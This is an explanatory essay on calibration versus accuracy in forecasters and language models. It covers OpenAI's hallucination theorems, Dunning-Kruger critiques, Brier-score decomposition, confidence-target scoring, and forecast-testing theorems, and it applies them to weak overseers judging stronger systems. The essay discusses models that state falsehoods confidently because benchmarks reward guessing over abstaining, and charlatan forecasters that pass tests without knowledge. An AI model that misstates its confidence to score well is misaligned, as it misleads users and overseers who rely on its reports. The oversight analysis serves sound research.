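# Whether honest uncertainty can be cheaper than knowledge, and what that means for oversight

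## The claim that knowing one's limits is cheap

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the claims to which it gives a 70 percent probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration differs from getting many answers right, because a forecaster that knows little can still report correctly how little it knows. The difference matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they sometimes state falsehoods with full confidence. Developers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

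OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (5 September 2025) responds to the common belief that only larger models could be intelligent enough to avoid hallucination. OpenAI replies that "it can be easier for a small model to know its limits". For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that knows some Māori must work out how far to trust its answer. OpenAI adds that, in general, being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

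The example and the general statement are slightly different claims. The example is about a model that recognises its ignorance of a whole field, while the general statement is about probabilities that match frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post, supports the general statement by pointing out that a model can satisfy a weak form of calibration without knowing anything about the language.

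### The opposite intuition

Many people would guess that knowing one's limits is hard, and a famous argument in psychology supports them. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the skills behind competence in a field are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence" in it. For example, people need a grasp of grammar both to write a grammatical sentence and to notice when a sentence breaks the rules. Those without it carry what Kruger and Dunning called a dual burden: they make mistakes and cannot see them. If the same held for language models, knowing its limits would be about as hard for a model as knowing the subject, and we would not expect a small model to do it well.

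Kruger and Dunning tested this on Cornell undergraduates, using tests of humor, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. The last of the four studies is the most interesting here because it changed how skilled people were. 140 students worked through ten logic puzzles, each asking which cards one must turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles but thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students then read a short training packet on logic while the other half did an unrelated task, and everyone went back over their own answers, marking each as right or wrong. Among the bottom quarter, the trained students marked 9.3 of the ten correctly and the untrained ones 3.5. The trained students in this group also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained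 ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that self-knowledge comes with skill, because the untrained students could have judged their answers accurately without knowing any logic. Their quarter of the class solved an average of 0.3 puzzles in ten, so a student who marked all their own answers as wrong would have been right about 9.7 of them on average, which is better than the trained students managed. A student would only need to know that they nearly always fail at puzzles of this kind, and they could learn that by having a handful of answers marked. The untrained students therefore lacked feedback as well as logic, and giving feedback takes different resources from teaching logic.

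The percentile figures have also drawn two decades of statistical criticism. If every student guessed their own percentile at random, students in the bottom quarter would average about the 12th percentile but guess about the 50th on average, so they would seem to overestimate themselves by nearly forty points. Real self-estimates do track real scores, but only loosely, and a loose correlation produces a milder version of the same pattern, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression alone should make the top quarter as wrong as the bottom quarter, whereas the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large.

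In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller explained that asymmetry without assuming that the unskilled are especially blind to their own ability. Most people rate themselves above average. This pushes every estimate upwards, which widens the error at the bottom and shrinks it at the top. When they statistically removed either regression to the mean or this general optimism, the asymmetry disappeared, and none of the candidate variables in their replication mediated the effect. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2022), Magnus and Peresetsky start instead from the fact that test scores have a floor and a ceiling, so somebody at the floor can only overestimate their score.

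The dispute continued in 2022, when *Skill and self-knowledge* reported an "empirical refutation" of the dual-burden account. A reply in the magazine *The Psychologist*, from the original authors' camp, points to measures that avoid regression altogether. For example, in a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed, and one can count how many of the 36 knew they had failed. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) traces one of the best-known results against the effect to a choice the researchers made when recoding the answers.

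Most of this criticism concerns the size and source of the overestimate, and it weakens the point about grammar less. Someone who cannot tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one cannot check their own sentences one by one, regardless of the percentile results.

Kruger and Dunning also limited their own claim. They wrote that people must know enough to think they can produce an answer before they can overestimate themselves. Most people, for example, can easily tell that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs. OpenAI made the same point about models 26 years later with its Māori example. So the two sides agree about total ignorance, and both expect the difficulty to begin with partial knowledge. The general claim about computation is still open and needs more exact terms.

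### Three forecasters and a thousand questions

Take 1,000 yes/no questions, of which 600 have the answer "yes". Three forecasters each state a probability of "yes" for every question.

- A knows the overall figure of 600 and nothing else. It says 60 percent every time.
- B knows 500 of the answers, 300 of them "yes" and 200 "no", and says 100 percent or 0 percent accordingly. On the other 500, of which 300 are also "yes", it says 60 percent.
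- C knows exactly what B knows, but wherever B says 60 percent, C says 100 percent. It is right on 800 questions (the 500 it knows and 300 lucky ones) and wrong on 200, and nothing in its forecasts marks off the lucky ones.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a forecaster answers correctly. If A must answer yes or no, its best strategy is to say "yes" every time, which gives an accuracy of 60 percent. B and C each reach 80 percent in the same way.

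Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecasting comparison from the statistician A. P. Dawid. The minimal requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. One could also require a match on just the days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. Dawid required much more: for every value t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days with forecast t. A meets this strict requirement because it always gives the same value, which matches the share of "yes" answers. B meets it with three values. C fails even the minimal requirement, because its average forecast is 80 percent and only 60 percent of the answers are "yes". Meeting the minimal requirement shows little on its own, however, since a forecaster could do so by picking 600 of the questions at random and giving 100 percent for those and 0 percent for the rest.

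Forecaster A lacks resolution, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. A constant forecast has no resolution because it gives every claim the same probability.

The Brier score puts calibration and resolution on one scale. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. A is off by 0.4 on 600 questions and by 0.6 on 400:

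$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24.$$

B has no error on half of the questions and matches A on the other half, which gives 0.12. C has an error of 1 on 200 of the 1,000 questions, which gives 0.20.

To see what goes into these numbers, group the questions by the forecast they received. Let $p_k$ be the forecast in group $k$, $w_k$ the share of all questions in that group, and $q_k$ the share of "yes" answers within it. Write $\bar{y}$ for the share of "yes" answers overall, the base rate. The average score within a group is

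$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The right-hand side shows why the Brier score suits a study of honesty. If $q_k$ is what a forecaster believes and $p_k$ is what it reports, the report has no effect on the second term, and the first term is smallest when the report equals the belief. Any departure from the belief therefore makes the expected score worse. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the standard term for a score with this property, "strictly proper".

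Averaging over the groups, and splitting the second term once more, leads to a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in these same steps:

$$\text{Brier} = M - R + U.$$

Here $M = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the miscalibration, $R = \sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$ is the resolution, and $U = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ is the base-rate uncertainty. (Much of the literature calls $M$ "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.) *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes miscalibration as the distance between the forecast and the best calibrated forecast one could make from the same information, resolution as how much that best forecast improves on the base rate, and uncertainty as the general difficulty of the questions, which the forecaster cannot influence.

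| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | Accuracy if made to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 80% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 80% |

A's row holds for any forecaster that always gives the base rate. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), this is the only perfectly calibrated forecast that doesn't discriminate between cases, and its score is exactly the base-rate uncertainty. That makes it a natural benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* calls a forecast useful if it scores below this term, which means its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. By this measure C is useful and A is not. A is perfectly calibrated but scores worst of the three, behind a forecaster that is wrong 200 times with complete confidence.

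C's miscalibration is also the easier of its two faults to repair. Anyone who marks enough of its answers will find that its "100 percent" answers are right 75 percent of the time (600 out of 800), and can read "100 percent" as 75 percent from then on. This removes the miscalibration and lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.15. The score stays above B's 0.12 because C gives the same confidence to 300 known answers and 500 guesses, and changing that number can't separate them.

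### Abstaining, and what it costs

So far all three forecasters have had to answer every question. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. If B answers only where it is certain, its coverage is 50 percent and its selective error is zero. C has full coverage and a selective error of 20 percent.

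Accuracy counts an abstention as not correct, so on an ordinary leaderboard B now gets 50 percent and C gets 80. This is the main complaint in OpenAI's post, which shows a similar contrast between two of the company's own models. To fix this, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has a positive expected score exactly when p is greater than t. At a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. B then abstains on 500 questions and scores 500, A abstains on every question and scores 0, and C scores minus 1,000.

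B keeps its clean record by giving up half of its coverage. Honest uncertainty can require three things: giving up coverage, doing computation, and obtaining labelled examples, meaning questions that come with their right answers. It is easy to reduce one of them by increasing another. A does hardly any computation, but somebody had to tell it about the 600. If the questions come from a large pool, a hundred labelled examples picked at random will usually put the estimate within ten percentage points of the truth. A hundred is enough whether the questions are about capital cities or unproved theorems, as long as someone can label them. Here the statement about computation looks entirely right, because A does the same work however hard the questions are. But to be certain about its 500 answers, B has to do whatever learning or computation those answers require.

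### Why an overseer would care

An overseer is a person or model that judges another system's outputs, and a weak overseer is less capable than the system it judges. Suppose each of the 1,000 questions is "Is this answer from the stronger system correct?" The stronger system is then right 600 times and wrong 400 times. A, B and C are three candidate overseers.

C approves 800 answers, 200 of them wrong. B approves 300, rejects 200, and passes the other 500 to a better judge, such as a human expert or a slower and more expensive model. If that second judge makes no mistakes, all 1,000 verdicts are right after it has checked 500 answers. With A, it would have to check all 1,000. With C, it would have to check the 800 approvals, and even that would be enough only if someone had already found that C's rejections are sound. B knows no more than C, but because B recognizes when it cannot judge,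 the second judge has less work to do.

Weak judges may be bad at recognizing their own limits. In one follow-up, Kruger and Dunning asked 17 students from the bottom quarter of their grammar test and 19 from the top quarter to grade five other people's tests. The grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 for the top group and 0.37 for the bottom group. The low scorers also did not lower their opinion of their own performance after reading better work. But this was a small study of people, and the task was grammar, where Kruger and Dunning said the ability to judge work is closest to the ability to do it. They thought other fields were different. A basketball coach who cannot dunk may still be a good judge of someone who can, and know that he cannot do it himself.

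### What "cheaper" could mean

The three forecasters suggest that the claim "being calibrated requires much less computation than being accurate" combines several questions, which take different amounts of computation to answer.

One is whether a forecaster is calibrated at all. A is, and the price was a single number.

Staying calibrated under audit is a harder test. An auditor is a procedure with limited computing power that checks for a mismatch between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose 400 of the questions concern geography and 320 of those have the answer "yes". An auditor that can recognise geography questions detects A's error immediately, because A forecasts 60 percent where the frequency is 80 percent. A could learn to forecast 80 percent for geography and about 47 percent for everything else, but the next auditor may sort the questions differently. How hard it is to stay calibrated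 therefore depends on what the auditor can detect.

Calibration also doesn't show whether a forecaster is aware of its own ignorance. B's 60 percent might be the best estimate anyone could give, as with the next toss of a weighted coin, or it might reflect something B doesn't know but a better forecaster would. B's number and calibration are the same either way. An overseer deciding whether to call in an expert needs to know which it is, since no expert could improve on the estimate for the coin.

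Never being wrong when one answers is a different requirement. Calibration does not guarantee it, because a calibrated forecaster is still wrong one time in a hundred when it says 99 percent. Always abstaining does guarantee it and takes no computation, but reduces coverage to zero. B is an intermediate case, since it answers 500 questions and gets every one right. The important measure for such a system is how much coverage it can keep when it has to be certain.

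Finally, the cases where it is easy for a model to know its limits tend not to be useful. The small model in OpenAI's example can avoid errors by declining every question in Māori, but whoever sent the questions still has to find someone who speaks Māori.

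## Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A needed only one number, the share of "yes" answers, to be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster can be calibrated with even less information. The proofs come from OpenAI's technical paper on hallucination and from older work on weather forecasters, though the two define "calibrated" slightly differently.

### What the hallucination theorem measures

The theorems in OpenAI's paper concern base models, which are language models trained only to imitate a large body of text. A base model assigns a probability to every piece of text. The paper considers only plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divides them into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but a well-trained model will still produce some.

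The proof needs a measure of miscalibration. Let $H$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\hat p(H)$ be the share of the model's own output that falls in $H$, and $p(H)$ the share of the training text that does. Then

$$\delta = |\hat p(H) - p(H)|.$$

One can estimate δ by drawing samples from the model and from the training text and counting how many of each fall in $H$. The definition of δ depends on truth only through the position of the threshold.

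A model with no knowledge can have a δ of zero. Suppose it gives every plausible text the same probability, $1/(|V|+|E|)$. This is below $1/|E|$, so $H$ is empty and both shares are zero. When asked for a birthday, such a model picks one of 365 dates at random. Each date has a probability of 1/365 and exactly one is right, so the model is also calibrated in the everyday sense, even though it gives the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

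Real base models are not uniform, but their training also pushes δ down. Developers train them to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text and is low when the model gives high probability to text that actually occurs. Suppose we multiply the probability of everything in $H$ by a factor $s$ and then rescale so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

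$$L(s) = L(1) - p(H)\log s + \log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(H)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(H)-p(H)$, which is δ up to its sign. If a model puts 80 percent of its probability on $H$ while only 70 percent of the training text lies there, the slope is 0.1 and a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of zero, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment. The adjustment takes a single number, like the repair that turned C's "100 percent" into 75. This is an argument about what training ought to do, since nobody has proved that a given training run reaches such a minimum, but OpenAI can point to a chart of GPT-4's confidence that fits it.

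The main theorem connects δ to errors. Mix valid training text and randomly drawn errors in equal parts, and use the model to sort them by calling everything in $H$ valid and everything else an error. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of errors in the text that the model itself produces. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

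The proof starts with the errors inside $H$. Each adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the rate of sorting mistakes but more than $1/|E|$ to the model's error rate, so within $H$ the model's error rate is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes. Outside $H$ the sorting mistakes are the valid texts, and twice their rate is the share of the training text that lies outside $H$. The share of the model's output that lies outside $H$ differs from this by at most δ. Valid texts outside $H$ make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, because there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each one outside $H$ has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the output outside $H$ must be errors.

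So a calibrated base model that cannot distinguish valid texts from errors must produce errors. The calibration term disappears if every question is multiple choice with one right answer and no option to abstain, because then even a miscalibrated model has to guess.

Birthdays show how large the effect can be, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. The paper calls a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. For facts without a pattern, the error rate is at least the singletons' share of the training examples, minus δ and some corrections for sample size. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The main correction is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples but less than 0.2 points for ten billion.

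The second half of the theorem is the closest the paper comes to proving that calibration takes little computation. It gives an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated in the theorem's sense (δ is zero) and whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton share. The algorithm memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses at random, but it also outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does for that question, whether or not it has memorised the answer. Its abstentions therefore carry no information about which answers it has memorised. If the text gives "I don't know" equally often for two people's birthdays, the algorithm abstains equally often on both, even if it has memorised one date and never seen the other.

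### A cipher that nobody can break

OpenAI's paper introduces computation with an example about encryption. Two people share a secret key and exchange encrypted messages. A model without the key gets questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where the original message was equally likely to be any of $|M|$ possible messages. The right message and "I don't know" both count as valid answers, and the other $|M|-1$ messages count as errors.

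With a secure cipher, no efficient program can tell a ciphertext paired with its true message from a mismatched pair much better than chance. The paper expresses this with a number β between 0 and 1. A program "β-breaks" the cipher if it sorts true pairs from mismatched ones with a mistake rate of at most $(1-\beta)/2$, so β is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect sorting. If the model does not β-break the cipher, its sorting mistakes exceed $(1-\beta)/2$, and putting this into the main theorem gives

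$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|M|-1} - \delta.$$

With a million possible messages, a β of 0.01 and a δ of zero, the model is wrong at least 98.9998 percent of the time.

A model can reach a δ of zero here by picking a message at random, which takes almost no computation. To be right, it has to break the cipher, which no feasible amount of computation can do if the cipher is good. The gap between the computation needed for calibration and for accuracy is about as large as it could be, which supports the general statement in OpenAI's post.

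But the calibrated model in this example gives a false decryption almost every time. A model that answers "I don't know" to every ciphertext never makes an error. This honest model always gives the same high-probability reply, which never occurs in the training text because that text always gives the decryption. So $\hat p(H)$ is 1, $p(H)$ is 0, and δ, the theorem's measure of miscalibration, is 1, the worst possible value. The same goes for the small model that declines every question in Māori, if the training text usually answers such questions.

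OpenAI also draws this conclusion, writing that models which do not err "must not be calibrated". That is slightly too strong, because the theorem requires a large δ only where the model cannot tell valid texts from errors. A perfect copy of the training distribution would have no errors and a δ of zero, though the paper notes that such a copy would take a prohibitive amount of training data.

### Two senses of "calibrated"

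In the theorems, a model is calibrated if the share of its output above a probability threshold matches the share of the training text above that threshold. Answering "I don't know" helps only if the text contains such answers at the same rate. In the public claim, a model is calibrated if its confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right, and it declines to answer when that confidence is too low. One could call the first calibration to the text and the second calibration about answers.

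The paper's proofs are about calibration to the text. The uniform model and the memorising algorithm both achieve this easily, and the theorems show that it leads to errors. A user or an overseer would want calibration about answers, for which the paper has an argument about incentives and a proposal.

If a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has a chance of being right. OpenAI examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give none. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains false statements.

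The proposed remedy is the confidence target $t$, with its penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) Many exams have penalised wrong answers. The new parts of the proposal are stating the target in each question's instructions and having established benchmarks adopt it. When the target is stated, one model can be best at every target, whereas a hidden target can favour a cautious model or a bold one depending on its value.

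A model has what OpenAI calls "behavioral calibration" if, at every target, it answers when its probability of being right is above the target and otherwise abstains. (OpenAI's written definition has the inequality reversed.) The model never has to state a percentage. An evaluator can ask the same questions at several targets and compare the accuracy and error rates.

C fails this check at a target of 90 percent, where no more than 10 percent of its answers should be wrong, because it answers all 1,000 questions at every target and gets 20 percent of them wrong. B passes. A also passes, because it answers "yes" to everything when the target is below 60 percent and abstains on everything when it is above. So behavioural calibration, like ordinary calibration, is possible without knowing anything about the individual questions. In a similar example from the paper, a model that always gave a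 wrong answer and always reported 0 percent confidence would get a perfect calibration score on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

The proposal also assumes that the model already has an accurate estimate of its probability of being right, and the paper has no theorem about how much computation that estimate takes. For the cipher the estimate is trivial, since every guess has the same one-in-a-million chance. Suppose instead that half the ciphertexts come from a weak cipher, and that the model can break only some of those. A model that always reported its average success rate as its confidence would still be calibrated, with no extra computation. To be useful, it would have to identify which ciphertexts it had decrypted correctly, and the unbreakable cipher example doesn't show how hard that is.

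### Calibrated against an opponent

Forecaster A could learn its one number from a sample because the sample came from the same pool as the questions. Someone who forecasts rain has no such pool, because next year's weather may not resemble this year's. In 1998 the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra published a theorem that doesn't need one. Their forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and then learns whether it rained. The forecaster can choose its forecasts so that they stay calibrated in the long run whatever the weather, even if an opponent picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad.

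The forecaster has to randomise. If an opponent could predict today's forecast, they could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and keep the day dry otherwise, and every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. When forecasts are random, the opponent can know the method and the entire history but not today's draw.

According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), by the game theorist Sergiu Hart, referees and editors rejected Foster and Vohra's result many times on the ground that it "cannot be true", and seven years passed between their technical report and its publication. Hart had found a simple proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster.

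Hart treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". The game lasts $T$ days and the forecaster chooses from $N$ evenly spaced probabilities, so each player has a finite number of strategies. The score is the average gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast, weighted by the number of those days.

Suppose for now that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices but not their outcomes. Then the forecaster can easily be calibrated by working out the probability of rain each day and announcing the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the average gap. Random variation adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$, because the $T$ days are spread over $N$ forecasts and the frequency of rain for each forecast tends to get closer to its expected value as its days accumulate. When $T$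 is at least $N^3$, this is also at most $1/(2N)$, so the total is at most $1/N$.

The forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy, so Hart uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to finite games in which players may randomise. By this theorem, if for every strategy of the rainmaker the forecaster has a reply that keeps the gap below $1/N$, then the forecaster also has a single strategy that keeps it below $1/N$ against every rainmaker. This step is not valid in general. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. It is valid here because the players can randomise and have a finite number of strategies.

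By this bound, reducing the average gap to ten percentage points takes 1,000 days, and reducing it to one point takes a million. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists without constructing it, but other proofs do construct one, and the classical constructions run efficiently.

The forecaster needs no meteorology and little computation, but it does need the right answer after every forecast. Its calibration therefore depends on labelled examples, and it could not calibrate itself on 1,000 questions that nobody was going to mark.

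Researchers are still working out exactly how many examples it takes. They usually state the total gap over $T$ days, which is at most about $T^{2/3}$ in Hart's proof. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026), that exponent stood for more than two decades until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount. The paper, from October 2026, gave the first explicit figure, $T^{0.662942288}$. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound for a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500. No method can do better than about $T^{0.543}$, or about 1,800 over the same period, a limit that *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) also credits to Dagan and colleagues. The proofs of the improved upper bounds use the minimax theorem, so they don't provide an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential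 Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) supplied an efficient one with an exponent slightly below 2/3.

None of this guarantees resolution. In *Calibration*, a survey of the work that followed their theorem, Foster and Vohra (2011) give the example of alternating dry and wet days. A forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who says 0 percent for each dry day and 100 percent for each wet day. One who says 10 percent for dry days and 90 percent for wet days is miscalibrated, although most people would rather plan their week with those forecasts than with the constant 50 percent.

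### When there are many possible outcomes

A rain forecast has two possible outcomes, but many forecasts have more. A language model, for example, chooses its next word from a vocabulary of many thousands. With $d$ possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of $d$ probabilities, and the number of distinguishable lists grows exponentially with $d$. The classical methods track every list, so the number of rounds they need also grows exponentially.

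Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, found evidence that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. They studied weak calibration, a smoothed version that counts each forecast partly towards several neighbouring values and that a forecaster can achieve without randomising. They proved that if some algorithm achieved it in a total time polynomial in both $d$ and the precision demanded, every problem in a class called PPAD would have an efficient randomised algorithm. The best-known problem in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by switching. Most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do this for every such game.

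The proof uses a calibrated forecaster to find equilibria. In each round the forecaster predicts what both players will do, and each player plays a slightly smoothed best reply to the prediction for the other. The frequencies of play then follow the best replies to the forecast. If the forecaster is calibrated, the frequencies also match the forecast, so the forecast is approximately a pair of best replies to itself, which makes it an approximate equilibrium.

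The result is narrower than its title suggests. Peng points out that it covers only forecasters that do not randomise, and only high precision, with an error that shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. Peng's own forecaster does randomise. For a fixed average error $\epsilon$, it needs about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ rounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in $d$, and each round takes little computation. The method is also very simple. Each day it picks one of its sub-forecasters at random and uses that sub-forecaster's report, which is how often each outcome has occurred in a recent stretch of time. The length of the stretch differs between sub-forecasters.

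Fishelson and Mohri (October 2026) reduced the required number of rounds to $d^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*. Their forecaster only averages past outcomes, giving the most recent a weight of 1, the one before it 1/3, then 1/5 and so on, and uses the same weights to choose among its earlier averages. Polynomial growth can still require very many rounds. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, ten outcomes and an average error of 10 percent would take ten billion rounds, whereas Hart's bound for rain is 1,000.

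High precision requires many rounds even with randomisation. Peng proved that every method needs at least about $d^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ rounds, again leaving out constants and smaller factors. If the error has to shrink in proportion to $1/d$, this number grows faster than any polynomial in $d$. The proof doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about computation, and because each round takes at least one step, the bound also applies to computing time. Having many outcomes therefore makes calibration computationally demanding only when high precision is also required. The uniform distribution over texts avoided this problem because δ compares only two numbers.

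### What passing a test proves

If a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything, a calibration test cannot show that it knows something. One could respond by making the test harder. Suppose two dry days and two wet days alternate forever, and a forecaster always gives a 50 percent chance of rain. Foster and Vohra show that this forecaster is calibrated overall, and on the odd days and the even days separately. But a test that checks only the days following two wet days will detect the forecaster's error, because those days are always dry.

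In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that adding more checks cannot solve the problem. His theorem covers every test that uses a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, and gives a forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of passing. For every such test, some forecaster with no knowledge of the weather has at least the same chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

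The proof follows the same route as Hart's. If the forecaster knew the strategy that generates the weather, it could pass by reporting the true probabilities, because the test is fair to experts. The minimax theorem then supplies one strategy that passes against all weather. Foster and Vohra suggest a deeper reason. Nature gains nothing by randomising over several probability distributions, since the mixture is itself a distribution that a forecaster could report. Keeping the test secret does not help much either, because the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones.

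Sandroni's theorem does not limit how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed that it can be enormous even when the test is quick to run. A 2006 version of the paper (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test based on factoring, or splitting a number into primes. The test treats the record of wet and dry days as a code for a number followed by a list of its possible factors. The forecaster fails only if the list is right and its forecasts, once the number was known, had given that list a probability below $\varepsilon$.

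A forecaster who reports the true probabilities rarely fails, because it can fail only when something happens that those probabilities gave less than an $\varepsilon$ chance. An ignorant forecaster has to pass the test on every sequence, including those that give a number and then its correct factors. It must therefore give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then factor a number by giving it to the forecaster, drawing lists of factors at random from the forecasts, and multiplying each list to check it. About $1/\varepsilon$ draws would usually be enough. Much of modern cryptography depends on the belief that no efficient method of factoring exists on ordinary computers.

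Fortnow and Vohra also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving problems believed to be even harder, which need a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. And for any limit on a forecaster's running time, they construct a somewhat slower test that every forecaster within the limit will eventually fail on some weather. To make a forecaster fail, they choose weather each day that the forecaster gave a probability of at most $1/2$. After $n$ days, the forecaster has given the whole sequence a probability of at most $1/2^n$, and the test fails anyone who gave the actual weather such a low probability.

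This seems to restore the difference between knowledge and ignorance, at least for forecasters with limited computing power, but only if the world itself is computationally hard. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm produces the weather, an uninformed forecaster (a "charlatan") that also runs in polynomial time can pass every polynomial-time test that is fair to experts. They found both positive and negative results for other definitions of a fair and discriminating test.

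The two findings are probably compatible, because only one of them lets the data depend on information the forecaster can't see. It is easy to write a program that picks two large primes, publishes their product and then reveals the primes. Fortnow and Vohra note that passing their test on such a source would mean factoring products of large primes. The program has the primes before it publishes the product, while a forecaster sees only the product. If each day's weather has to be computed from the public record alone, that advantage disappears, and a forecaster with similar computing power no longer has to solve a harder problem than generating the weather. On this reading, limits on computation help expose an ignorant forecaster when outcomes depend on hidden information that is hard to recover, and otherwise protect it from exposure.

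A weak overseer who tests one stronger system by comparing its probabilities with outcomes is in the same position as the tester in the theorem. Scoring rules alone do not get around the theorem. Foster and Vohra explain that to judge a single forecaster by its score, a tester must know in advance what score the true probabilities would earn, which depends on how predictable the world is. A Brier score of 0.24 is excellent for tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, but poor for questions that B could half answer.

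*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. The contract must have terms that an informed forecaster would accept and an uninformed one would refuse. No such contract exists when expertise consists only of knowing which model of the world is correct.

Comparing forecasters works better. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their track records can identify which one in a fixed number of days, without any prior knowledge of the world. The overseer in the previous section's example could likewise rank B above A by their Brier scores without knowing how hard the questions were. But the comparison needs at least one informed forecaster. Foster and Vohra report a result by Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni that when none of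 the forecasters knows the truth, they can still independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test however the outcomes turn out.

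## Calibration that a limited auditor cannot fault

Foster and Vohra's forecaster has to cope with any weather. Most forecasters have an easier task, because their questions keep coming from roughly the same source. But they may have to satisfy auditors who care about particular kinds of question, like the auditor who caught forecaster A on the 400 geography questions.

A forecaster needs only one number to satisfy an auditor who just counts the "yes" answers, but needs the true probabilities to satisfy auditors with unlimited power. A theorem about the cases between these extremes gives the strongest support yet to the idea that honest uncertainty takes little computation.

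### From groups to auditors

In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum defined two standards for forecasts over a collection of groups, such as geography questions, questions about dates and questions longer than twenty words. The groups may overlap. A forecaster is multiaccurate if its average forecast in every group matches the share of "yes" answers there. It is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group, at every forecast value. For example, of the geography questions given 70 percent, about 70 percent have the answer "yes".

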